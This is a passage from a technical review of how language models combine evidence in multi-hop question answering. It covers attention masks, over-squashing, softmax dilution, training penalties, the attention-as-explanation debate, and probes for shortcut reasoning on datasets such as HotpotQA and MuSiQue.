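| Model | Accuracy, ordinary mask | Accuracy, two-way mask | Forward lead, ordinary mask | Forward lead, two-way mask |
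|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.14 | 30.30 | 8.06 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.06 | 44.78 | 4.47 | 1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.23 | 52.15 | 4.35 | 3.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.05 | 62.96 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.34 | 64.88 | 2.68 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.06 | 40.85 | 3.73 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.57 | 59.60 | 3.69 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.51 | 65.48 | 3.35 | 2.61 |

With the ordinary mask, all eight models now did better when the documents appeared in the order of the reasoning steps. They had not learned this from the training documents, whose order had almost no correlation with the order of the steps. The two-way mask made every model more accurate and reduced the advantage of this order in every case. This is quite strong evidence that the ordinary mask hinders the models, because the models in each pair differ only in the mask.

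The size of the effect is less certain. On 2,417 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about one point, so the 0.54-point gain for the 14-billion-parameter model could easily be chance. Document order seems to explain only part of the larger gains. If the two-way mask helped only by letting early documents draw on later ones, the forward order should give most of the same benefit under the ordinary mask. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gives 1.4 points of the 4.9. The rest may come from the question, which follows the documents in the prompt. The two-way mask appears to let the documents' vectors depend on the question, which the ordinary mask prevents.

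Document order matters most when the link between documents is hardest to spot. Huang and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models on the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that require an unstated inference, such as finding a grandfather through a father. With the ordinary mask, Qwen2.5 7B got about 39% right in forward order and 27% in backward order. The two-way mask cut this gap from 12 points to 5 and raised accuracy in the original order from 33% to 41%. But the version without fine-tuning reached 50%, under slightly more lenient scoring, when the prompt asked it to write out its reasoning first. Order then made almost no difference to its accuracy. Text that a model writes after reading all the documents can draw on all of them, so the mask matters less.

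Huang and colleagues also compared these models with Flan-T5, a family of *encoder-decoder* models, in which a two-way encoder reads the input and a separate decoder writes the answer. Without fine-tuning on MuSiQue, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 47.3%, compared with 37.1% for Qwen2.5 14B when both had to answer directly. Architecture can't explain the whole gap, because the models were trained on different data and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 50.2% after fine-tuning, even with the ordinary mask.

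Flan-T5's encoder has no left-to-right mask, yet the 3-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 points higher with documents in forward order than in backward order. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Flan-T5's training data, because two other encoder-decoders showed no such preference. Since a model can favor the forward order without a mask, comparing masks within the same model gives better evidence of a mask's effect.

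### Over-squashing

A decoder-only model predicts the next token from the final vector of the last position, so any information it uses from the input has to reach that vector. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues examine how much information from each token reaches it. They call the loss of this information *over-squashing*, a term from research on networks that process graphs.

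Information can reach the last position by many routes, because in each layer it can either stay where it is or move to any later position. In an input of five tokens and a network of three layers, the first token has 15 routes to the end, and the tokens after it have 10, 6, 3 and 1. Their theorem limits how strongly the final vector *y*ₙ can depend on the token *v*ᵢ:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\| \;\le\; C \sum_{\text{routes from } i \text{ to } n} \;\; \prod_{\text{steps of the route}} \bar{\alpha}$$

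*C* is a constant, and each ᾱ is the rescaled attention weight for one step, with 1 added if the information stays in place. A token whose routes all have low weights can barely affect the prediction, but a high limit doesn't guarantee that the information survives. The proof also simplifies the network by treating the attention weights as independent of the input.

The earliest tokens have the most routes to the point of prediction, even though they are furthest from it. Barbero, Banino and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 1.5, a commercial model of the time. When they gave it a long row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it was answering "one" by the time the row reached 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Alternating ones and zeros made the task easier, so repetition was part of the difficulty.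 They tested copying and counting, and the results may not hold for ordinary prose with two supporting sentences.

Other theoretical work also finds that the mask favours early tokens and that this effect grows with depth. Suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. With five tokens, each makes up 20% of the last position's vector after one layer. After two layers, the first token makes up 46% and the last only 4%. Wu, Wang and colleagues proved that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, provided that attention is the only route for information.

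Real transformers have another route, the *residual connection*, which adds each layer's input to its output so that a position keeps a copy of its own content. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, showed that this restores the influence of the last token and leaves the middle of the text with the least. The resulting U-shape was present in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, and removing RoPE barely changed it. The U-shape remained after training, although the trained model also had sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) also takes the attention weights of trained models into account, and its predictions closely match measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset.

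Researchers still disagree about how much of the U-shape comes from the architecture. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained small attention-only networks, and the U-shape appeared only if the relevant item in the training data was usually first or last. Those networks had no residual connections, which may explain the difference. The proofs in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) don't show that the mask and residual connections always produce the effect. Chowdhury doesn't claim that this kind of influence measures how often a model retrieves the right fact.

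All of these results concern a token's position in the input, not the distance between two supporting sentences. Position and distance can have opposite effects. In a model with a strong U-shape, position would favor two supporting sentences at opposite ends of a long text over two adjacent ones in the middle.

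## Why does attention settle on one sentence, and does that cause the wrong answer?

Even when information from sentence 1 of the bell passage reaches sentence 6, a model can give sentence 6 too little weight to answer from it. Trivedi and colleagues saw this in Multee, whose relevance weights concentrated on the best-matching sentence. The softmax function, the training objective and the wording of the question can all make a model concentrate its attention on one sentence. It is harder to show that this concentration causes wrong answers, because models also concentrate their attention when they answer correctly.

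### Competition for a fixed total

Suppose a passage has two supporting sentences, with scores of 4 and 2, and every distractor scores 0. These are the softmax weights for a passage of 20 sentences and one of 200.

| Passage | Sentence scoring 4 | Sentence scoring 2 | All distractors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 distractors | 68.3% | 9.2% | 22.5% |
| 198 distractors | 21.0% | 2.8% | 76.2% |

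The extra distractors in the longer passage reduce the weights on both supporting sentences. The ratio between those two weights stays at *e*², or about 7.4 to 1, because it depends only on the difference between the sentences' scores.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax attention must disperse like this as the number of items grows, even if the task is only to find the largest one. A model can offset the dilution by scoring relevant items higher, but the lead they need grows with the logarithm of the input length, according to *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025). To hold half of the total weight, a single sentence must score 2.9 higher than each of 18 equally scored distractors, or 5.3 higher than each of 198.

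Some remedies for dilution make the tilt worse. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces failed retrieval from large document collections to softmax dispersion, and one remedy it tests multiplies every score by *s* log *N*, where *N* is the size of the collection and *s* is a tuned constant. With the starting value of *s*, 0.43, the first supporting sentence in the 200-sentence example above would get 96.9% of the weight and the distractors together would get 2.1%. The second supporting sentence would get 1.0%, which is less than before. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* replaces softmax with a function that can assign weights of exactly zero. In one version, sparsemax, the sentence scoring 4 would take all the weight and the sentence scoring 2 would get none. These figures hold for one attention head with fixed scores. A model trained with either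 function could learn different scores or use different heads for the two sentences.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured this competition inside five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu picked the eight attention heads that attended most to the statement when it stood alone, then tracked their attention to it when other text surrounded it. Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly when the surrounding text was up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. When other statements about secret codes filled the same space, it answered only 11% to 21% correctly at lengths from 8,000 tokens up.

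Across 126,473 shorter trials on all five models, the attention left on the statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while input length explained 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5 1.5B did well until the statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then quickly got worse. If a similar threshold applies to multi-sentence questions, the lower-scoring supporting sentence will usually fall below it first.

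Almost all the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. An input with two codes for the same river has no single correct answer, so at least part of this loss isn't a failure of attention. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without a second code for the river, accuracy stayed at 97% or more even when there were statements about the codes of other things.

Sentence 4 of the bell passage resembles these harmless statements because it has the same form as sentence 6 but is about a different person. However, Liu's question names the river, whereas the question about the bell doesn't name Edda Voss. A distractor that would be easy to ignore in a single-fact question can therefore seem as relevant as the supporting sentence in a multi-sentence one.

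### What training rewards

Trivedi and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty that trained Multee's relevance weights to agree with the marked sentences. If αᵢ is the relevance weight of sentence *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a marked sentence and 0 for any other, the penalties are

$$L_{\text{IR Sum}} = \sum_i \alpha_i (1 - y_i), \qquad L_{\text{BCE}} = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \ln \alpha_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\alpha_i) \,\big]$$

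*IR Sum*, the penalty that concentrated the weights on one or two sentences, is the total weight on irrelevant sentences. *BCE*, the penalty they adopted, is binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. Precision and recall refer to the answer options that the model chose, as in F1a, not to sentences. On the development questions, both changed as follows, in percent.

| Penalty | Precision | Recall |
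|---|---|---|
| IR Sum | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 58.0 | 83.2 |

These figures imply an F1a of about 64 for IR Sum and 68 for BCE. The BCE figure agrees with the GloVe version's score in the ablations. In the same ablations, setting every relevance weight to 1 gave 67.3. If the IR Sum model was otherwise the same, then training it to concentrate gave a lower score than using no relevance weights.

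Trivedi and colleagues don't derive why the two penalties behave so differently, but it follows from the formulas. Softmax weights sum to 1, so IR Sum equals 1 − *R*, where *R* is the total weight on the marked sentences. Two marked sentences with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore score exactly as well as two with 0.5 each. The penalty is indifferent to the split, but gradient descent isn't. If *z*ₖ is the score of a marked sentence before the softmax, then

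$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{IR Sum}}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha_k (1 - R)$$

This is how much a training step raises the sentence's score, up to a constant, and it is proportional to the weight the sentence already has. In the 20-sentence passage above, it is 0.154 for the sentence scoring 4 and 0.021 for the one scoring 2, so each step widens the gap between them. Once *R* is close to 1, both amounts are almost zero, and the penalty cannot correct the imbalance.

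Cross-entropy has the opposite effect if it applies to the softmax weights, as Trivedi and colleagues describe. The term −ln αᵢ becomes very large when a marked sentence has almost no weight. With two marked sentences, the loss is lowest, at 1.39, when each has half the weight, and it rises to 4.62 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. In the same 20-sentence passage, a training step would lower the first supporting sentence's score by 0.21, on the scale used above, and raise the second's by 0.84.

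The penalty can't explain the LEGO failure, though, because the model that failed was trained with cross-entropy. Its attention weights settled on one sentence even though cross-entropy favors spreading them over all the marked sentences. That suggests the model couldn't recognize the distant sentence as relevant.

Most models train without marked sentences, and the theory for them is less direct. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient descent on a model with a single softmax attention step moves its attention towards a solution that separates the locally best tokens from the others, which makes attention a way of selecting tokens. This is plausible because the model's simplest version outputs a weighted average of one number per token, and an average is highest when all the weight is on the largest number. Such a model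 gives no extra weight to a sentence that matters only in combination with another. In a full network, later layers process the average further, so training can reward combinations. The theorem is therefore better evidence of a tendency in simple attention than of what a large language model will do.

### The question names only the first hop

A model can also misjudge the second supporting sentence because of what it compares that sentence with. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, studied this outside the network, in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a program searches for passages and gives them to a language model. Such systems often check each passage separately and drop those that seem irrelevant. Kumar tested how well these checks distinguish gold paragraphs from distractors on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, scoring all 10 or 20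 paragraphs that come with each question.

One score was the similarity between a vector for the question and a vector for the paragraph. Another was the probability that the paragraph entails the question rewritten as a statement. For example, "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception". Kumar reports the *AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen gold paragraph scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For comparison, the table includes SQuAD, a dataset whose questions each need only one paragraph.

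| Dataset | AUC, similarity | AUC, entailment |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.933 | 0.927 |
| HotpotQA | 0.887 | 0.643 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.807 | 0.523 |
| MuSiQue | 0.762 | 0.560 |

The entailment check works well when one paragraph is enough to answer the question, but it performs close to chance on two of the three multi-hop datasets. According to Kumar, this is because no single paragraph entails the answer to a multi-hop question, and the paragraph with the answer is often one the question doesn't name. For example, one HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The question names the film, but the answer is in the paragraph about the actress, Shirley Temple.

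Comparison questions make a good control because they name both of their subjects. On HotpotQA's bridge questions, similarity had an AUC of 0.927 for gold paragraphs without the answer and 0.796 for those with it. On comparison questions, the figures were 0.969 and 0.972. Kumar acknowledges that the gap on bridge questions is close to a restatement of what similarity measures, since a question's vector naturally lies near the vectors of whatever the question names.

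More surprisingly, when Kumar also gave the entailment model the correct answer as part of the statement, its AUC on HotpotQA rose only to 0.669. Multee's hypotheses similarly contain a candidate answer. "The person who cast the bell at Tarn grew up in Bergen" shares the word "Bergen" with sentence 6, but sentence 6 alone is not evidence about who cast the bell.

More hops made the problem worse. On MuSiQue, the AUC of similarity fell from 0.819 for two-hop questions to 0.677 for four-hop ones. The AUC of entailment also fell, but it was already so close to chance that the confidence intervals overlap, and Kumar doesn't claim a trend.

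When the statement contained the correct answer, the mean entailment probability on HotpotQA was 0.103 for a single gold paragraph and 0.560 for the two gold paragraphs together. Length doesn't explain the increase. In a check on 200 questions, the gold pair scored 0.540, while a gold paragraph joined to a distractor scored only 0.127 despite being longer on average. A model that scores passages one at a time and discards the weak ones may therefore discard a passage that would have scored well together with its partner. When Kumar filtered paragraphs this way before passing them to Qwen2.5 1.5B, exact match was 13.4 points lower on HotpotQA, 6.2 lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.2 lower on the two-hop questions of MuSiQue than when all five retrieved paragraphs were passed on.

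Asking about one hop at a time made the entailment model's scores much more accurate. MuSiQue includes the sub-question for each hop, and Kumar used these sub-questions to test whether the model could find the paragraph for a later hop. The AUC was 0.546 with a statement based on the original question and 0.840 with one based on the correct sub-question. The second figure hardly depended on the number of hops (0.848, 0.849 and 0.804 for two, three and four).

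Those sub-questions already contain the answers to earlier hops, which a real system would have to find for itself. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote the sub-question after seeing the top retrieved paragraph, the AUC was 0.637, and only two-hop questions improved. When it saw only the original question, the AUC was 0.533, slightly worse than with no decomposition. That fits the bell example, where nobody can write "In which town did Edda Voss grow up?" without having read sentence 1. Kumar didn't test whether the repaired check leads to better final answers.

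Search programs have the same difficulty. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, describe a search for the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont. The search next needed the document about her father, George II, Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont, but it kept returning King George II of Great Britain and a Princess Amelia. After finding a clue, their method subtracts from the question's vector the part that points in the clue's direction, so that the next search depends more on what remains unanswered.

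All of these programs score passages from outside and mostly one at a time, as Multee does in the first step of its relevance module. In a transformer, one layer can connect the bell with Voss, and a later layer can then search for sentences about Voss. The wording of the question therefore explains Multee's concentration on one sentence better than it explains a large language model's, because the large language model would also have to fail at this second search.

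### Do wrong answers come with more concentrated attention?

If concentration were the fault, attention should be more concentrated when a model is wrong. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in their study of document order. They measured how much attention each document received while a language model wrote its answer. For a document *d* in layer *l*, their *Information Contribution* score is

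$$\text{IC}_l(d) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \sum_{t \in d} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{a,t}$$

Here *m* is the number of answer tokens, *n* is the number of attention heads, and the last term is the attention weight from answer token *a* to document token *t* in head *h*. The score is the share of attention the document gets, averaged over heads and answer tokens.

Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the MuSiQue development questions with the documents in 20 random orders and had it answer directly. For each attempt, they recorded the highest score of any document. The median of these highest scores was 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones. Both medians are above 1, which is impossible for an average of shares, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the scale, so only the comparison between the two numbers is informative.

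Attention usually peaked on the document for the last hop, which contains the answer. When the model was wrong, its attention was more evenly divided between that document and those for the earlier hops. When a model without fine-tuning was wrong, the most attended distractor also got almost as much attention as the gold documents.

Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 28.6% with the original document order to 33.7% by keeping, for each question, the answer from the order with the highest peak attention. Choosing among ten orders this way gave 49.3% on one type of question from 2WikiMultiHopQA, against an average of 42.1%, and 19.4% on another, against an average of 15.0%. Because the choice is between orders of the same question, these gains can't come simply from easy questions having higher peaks. But the highest peaks tended to occur when the last-hop document was near the end of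 the input, and that position could raise the peak and improve the answer without one causing the other.

These results don't contradict the observation about Multee, because attention peaked on different kinds of text. Qwen2.5 concentrated on the document containing the answer as it wrote the answer, whereas the best-matching sentence in the LEGO example didn't contain the answer. For the question about the bell, concentrating on sentence 6 is fine if the model has already worked out that Voss cast the bell, but if it concentrates on sentence 1, it doesn't get the name of the town.

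A peak in attention on the right document also doesn't show that the model combined information across documents. When Huang and colleagues removed the first-hop document, attention on the last-hop document barely changed, and it changed least for three-hop and four-hop questions. Attention could therefore look much the same whether the model reasoned through all the hops or guessed the answer from the last document.

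Distance also affected attention differently than it did in Multee. Huang and colleagues placed the gold documents in reasoning order and varied the number of distractors between them. With no distractors, attention declined steadily from the last hop back to the first. With five, the first-hop document got more attention than any other except the last. They suggest that at longer distances the last-hop document's vectors retain less information about the first document, so the model has to attend to it directly. They didn't test this explanation, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models ignore other supporting text when it is distant.

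The better evidence that concentration does harm comes from Multee's two penalties, because Trivedi and colleagues changed the concentration themselves. Recall was almost 15 points lower with IR Sum, the penalty that concentrated the weights. A model that lacks part of the evidence should reject more correct options, as this one did. But the penalty affected the training of the whole network, not just the final weights. A more cautious model would also have lower recall and slightly higher precision, although the gain in precision here was very small for such a large loss of recall. The results aren't split by distance, so they don't show whether the additional errors were on questions whose supporting sentences are far apart.

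### What an attention map can show

The diagnosis of Multee relied on reading its attention weights, a practice that researchers began to debate in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights don't reliably show which inputs were responsible for a prediction. They tested BiLSTM models with an attention layer on top, a design somewhat similar to Multee's, on text classification, entailment and question answering.

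Their first test compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how strongly a small change to the word affects the output, and *leave-one-out* is how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the words identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Three of their tasks came from bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, and needed one, two or three supporting facts.

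| Supporting facts | BiLSTM, attention and gradient | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Context-free encoder, attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The agreement is weak for the BiLSTM and much stronger for an encoder that processes each word without its context. Jain and Wallace think this is because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information from the others. The attention layer assigns a weight to each position, and a heatmap displays that weight as though it belonged to the word there. The BiLSTM answered only 48% of questions correctly on the two-fact task and 62% on the three-fact task, so these attention patterns come largely from models that struggled to combine facts.

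In a second test, the researchers kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste", but different weights that favored other words, notably "was", produced the same verdict.

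Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test. Attention weights come from components trained together with the rest of the model, so weights imposed from outside don't show what the model would do. A two-class classifier also reduces hundreds of weights to a single number, so many different combinations will give the same result. In their view, another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

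They also ran tests on classification tasks. Forcing all attention weights to be equal hardly changed the F1 on several datasets (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles), so the models didn't need attention there and those datasets couldn't be used to settle the argument. On the other datasets, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original model with attention as different as possible from the original's. They found such models, but the attention was less extreme than the patterns Jain and Wallace had constructed separately for each text.

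Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that saw every word without context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of the model trained to differ. Trained attention therefore carries information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also caution against treating attention as the one *faithful* explanation of a prediction, meaning one that describes what the model actually computed. They distinguish this from a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a reader but may not describe that computation.

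Only Jain and Wallace tested question answering, the task that matters most here. Wiegreffe and Pinter left it out, but they note that shuffling attention in the earlier experiments changed the answers to questions about CNN news articles quite a lot. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed setting the dispute aside. Methods such as gradients and leave-one-out are designed to find out which inputs a prediction depended on, so there is little reason to prefer attention if that is the aim.

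The argument has since moved on to language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. Attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24% at short range, but the behavior of two models didn't change, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and the effects on the fourth roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without controlling it.

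Liu's finding that attention predicts errors need not conflict with this, because the two studies measured different things. Liu measured the attention that eight selected heads gave to the one statement containing the answer, while Dangal and Shakya changed the attention that all heads gave to words that contain no answers. Liu also ran no intervention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) used a more relevant intervention, an instruction that names the documents the model needs, but this also shortens the list of documents the model has to search.

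In Multee, a low relevance weight means more than in most networks, because it scales down a sentence wherever the model combines information. Even so, information from the first sentence of the LEGO passage could have reached the answer indirectly. Multee computes its word vectors and runs its first BiLSTM layer over the whole paragraph before it separates the sentences, so the vectors for "them" in the fourth sentence could contain some information about LEGO. The weights show that the model made little direct use of the first sentence, but they don't rule out that it had access to the information there.

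Trivedi and colleagues could have tested this in Multee with a fairly simple experiment: take the failed questions, give the marked sentences equal weights, and leave the rest of the trained network unchanged. If the answers had become correct, the concentration would have been the cause. If they had stayed wrong, the more likely cause would be that the sentence vectors never contained the link between the sentences, and the concentrated weights would be a symptom.

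## Does a correct answer show that the model combined the sentences?

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model combined the supporting sentences, because one of them is often enough to find or guess the answer. If the bell passage lacked sentence 4, about Jonas Reck, sentence 6 would be the only sentence about anyone growing up in a town. A model could then answer "Bergen" without identifying who cast the bell.

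A model that ignores distant sentences can therefore still score well. According to its developers, Multee failed when it ignored the sentence containing the answer. If it ignored the other sentence, it could still answer correctly, and its accuracy would not reflect the omission.

### Reading one sentence or one paragraph at a time

The earliest tests, from 2019, used models that could not combine sentences. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained networks to score each sentence against the question without information from the other sentences. The network chose the highest-scoring sentence, and the choice counted as correct if that sentence contained the answer.

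They tested a simple and a stronger network on HotpotQA and on WikiHop, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that draw on several Wikipedia documents. For comparison, they also used SQuAD, whose questions mostly need one sentence. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a sentence containing the answer.

| Dataset | Stronger network | Simple network | Random choice |
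|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.0 | 70.0 | 22.1 |
| WikiHop | 66.1 | 60.9 | 6.5 |
| HotpotQA | 57.2 | 45.4 | 5.4 |

One HotpotQA question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is meant to link the family to the Oberoi Group, and then the group to Delhi. But the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find the answer by matching words.

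These figures probably overstate how many questions a model could answer from a single sentence. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

Many of WikiHop's multiple-choice questions could also be answered without the documents. A network that was given only the question and the answer options got 59.7%, while three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Chen and Durrett did not test MultiRC or OpenBookQA, the multiple-choice datasets on which Trivedi and colleagues evaluated Multee, because the answers there may not appear directly in the text.

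Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, went further by having a BERT-based model answer HotpotQA questions while reading only one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for "no answer here", then kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. Its F1 was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

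People can also answer many bridge questions without the gold paragraph for the first hop. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in natural language processing. Students who saw all ten paragraphs had an F1 of 87.4, and those who saw all but that gold paragraph had an F1 of 82.1.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak. In the question about the actress who played Corliss Archer, for example, only one actress in the ten paragraphs had held a government position. Another 26 contained redundant clues. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and the remaining four had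 faulty annotations.

Stronger distractors only partly stopped a model from answering questions using a single paragraph. Min and colleagues took 50 candidate paragraphs per question from Wikipedia and kept the eight that their single-paragraph model scored highest. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph, and on those that clearly required two facts, the model did little better than chance.

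These results are out of date as measurements of what models can do, but they remain relevant because they concern the questions in HotpotQA, which researchers still use.

### Piecing an answer together from separate parts

The single-paragraph results show that shortcuts exist, but it is harder to establish whether an ordinary model relies on them when given the whole text. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a probe that tests this in any model. "DiRe" stands for *disconnected reasoning*, the paper's term for reaching the right output without using one supporting fact to select or interpret another.

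The probe splits the supporting facts into two non-empty groups, *F*₁ and *F*₂, and runs the model *M* twice, each time with one group missing from the context *C*. A model meets the DiRe condition on a question *Q* if some split exists for which

$$\text{combine}\big(M(Q,\, C \setminus F_1),\; M(Q,\, C \setminus F_2)\big) = \text{correct output}$$

The method for combining the two runs' outputs has to be trivial. It keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence when the task is to answer the question, and merges the two lists when the task is to name the supporting facts. Neither run includes all the evidence, so a correct result can't come from connecting the facts within the text.

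In the bell passage, the only split puts sentence 1 in one group and sentence 6 in the other. A model might give these answers, with invented confidences:

| Passage | Without sentence 1 | Without sentence 6 | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other sentences present | Bergen (0.5) | Lund (0.8) | Lund, wrong |
| Sentence 4 also left out | Bergen (0.9) | Tarn (0.3) | Bergen, correct |

When the passage includes sentence 4, the model can't choose between the two towns without sentence 1 and confidently picks the wrong one without sentence 6, so the probe finds no shortcut. When sentence 4 is removed, the model answers correctly in both partial runs, so a correct answer to the full passage would be weak evidence that it had connected the sentences.

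A question with *n* supporting facts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, or three ways for three facts and seven for four. The probe has to try every split because a model might properly connect the first two facts of a three-hop question but find the third independently, and only a split that keeps the first two together would reveal this.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to HotpotQA, treating each gold paragraph as one fact. They tested XLNet, a transformer from 2019, and a recurrent network with older word vectors. XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of it. The recurrent network had an F1 of only 60.2, but disconnected reasoning left about the same number of points unaccounted for. Most of XLNet's apparent improvement over the recurrent network therefore came from questions that a model could answer without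 connecting the paragraphs.

A version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time served as a check on the probe. It scored almost the same on the probe as on the original questions, as expected if the probe detects disconnected reasoning.

The remaining 54.4 points are an upper estimate of how much XLNet relied on shortcuts, because a model that can guess an answer from half the evidence may still combine both halves when it has them. The probe also penalises a model that already knows one of the facts and connects it correctly to the other. The probe treats the context as an unordered set of facts, so applying it to running text such as MultiRC's would require carefully replacing sentences instead of deleting them.

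Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a harder task, in which the model has to recognise when a supporting paragraph is missing. The model gets credit for an answer only if it classifies the complete context as complete and every incomplete version as incomplete. An XLNet model trained to use disconnected reasoning reached an F1 of 40.7 on this task, compared with 59.8 on the original task.

### Filtering out shortcuts in advance

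Trivedi and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts while building the MuSiQue dataset. They reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, and the hops are independent, it gets a *k*-hop chain right with probability *p*ᵏ. A model that skips to the last hop and guesses is right with some probability *r*, however long the chain is. They wanted *r* to stay below *p*ᵏ, so that following the chain would be more accurate than the shortcut. For example, with *p* = 0.8, the full chain succeeds 64% of the time for two hops and 41% for four, so a shortcut with *r* = 0.5 would be worse than the full chain on two-hop questions but better on four-hop ones.

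Many HotpotQA questions can be answered without combining sentences. One asks which satirical novel the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. The writer is Kurt Vonnegut, but a model needn't find that out, because the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person who is best known for a satirical novel.

The main filter would have caught this. The developers removed the first hop's answer from the second hop's question, then gave trained models the altered question with its gold paragraph and nine distractors. They rejected the question if the models' average F1 was above 0.75, or if it was above 0.25 and the models had also identified the supporting paragraph perfectly. A second filter removed first-hop questions that models could answer without any text and kept the other 74.5%.

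MuSiQue's training questions also share no single-hop question, answer to one, or supporting paragraph with its development or test questions, so memorising the training set helps less. Its distractors are drawn from paragraphs that support other questions, so the supporting paragraphs don't stand out as they do in older datasets. A model given no question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6 on HotpotQA and 92.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 0 on MuSiQue.

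The table shows the answer F1 of a model that reads only one paragraph, and the F1 that a strong model can reach when trained to use disconnected reasoning.

| Dataset | One paragraph | Disconnected reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 37.8 |

The single-paragraph model scored 32.0 on MuSiQue, compared with 59.2 without the two question filters and 85.1 with an ordinary random division into training and test questions. But 32.0 is still a large part of the 49.8 that the best complete model reached. When the developers repeated the main filter on the finished development set with newly trained models, about a fifth of the second-hop questions failed it. The filters also relied on versions of Longformer from 2020, and a current model may easily find shortcuts that those models missed.

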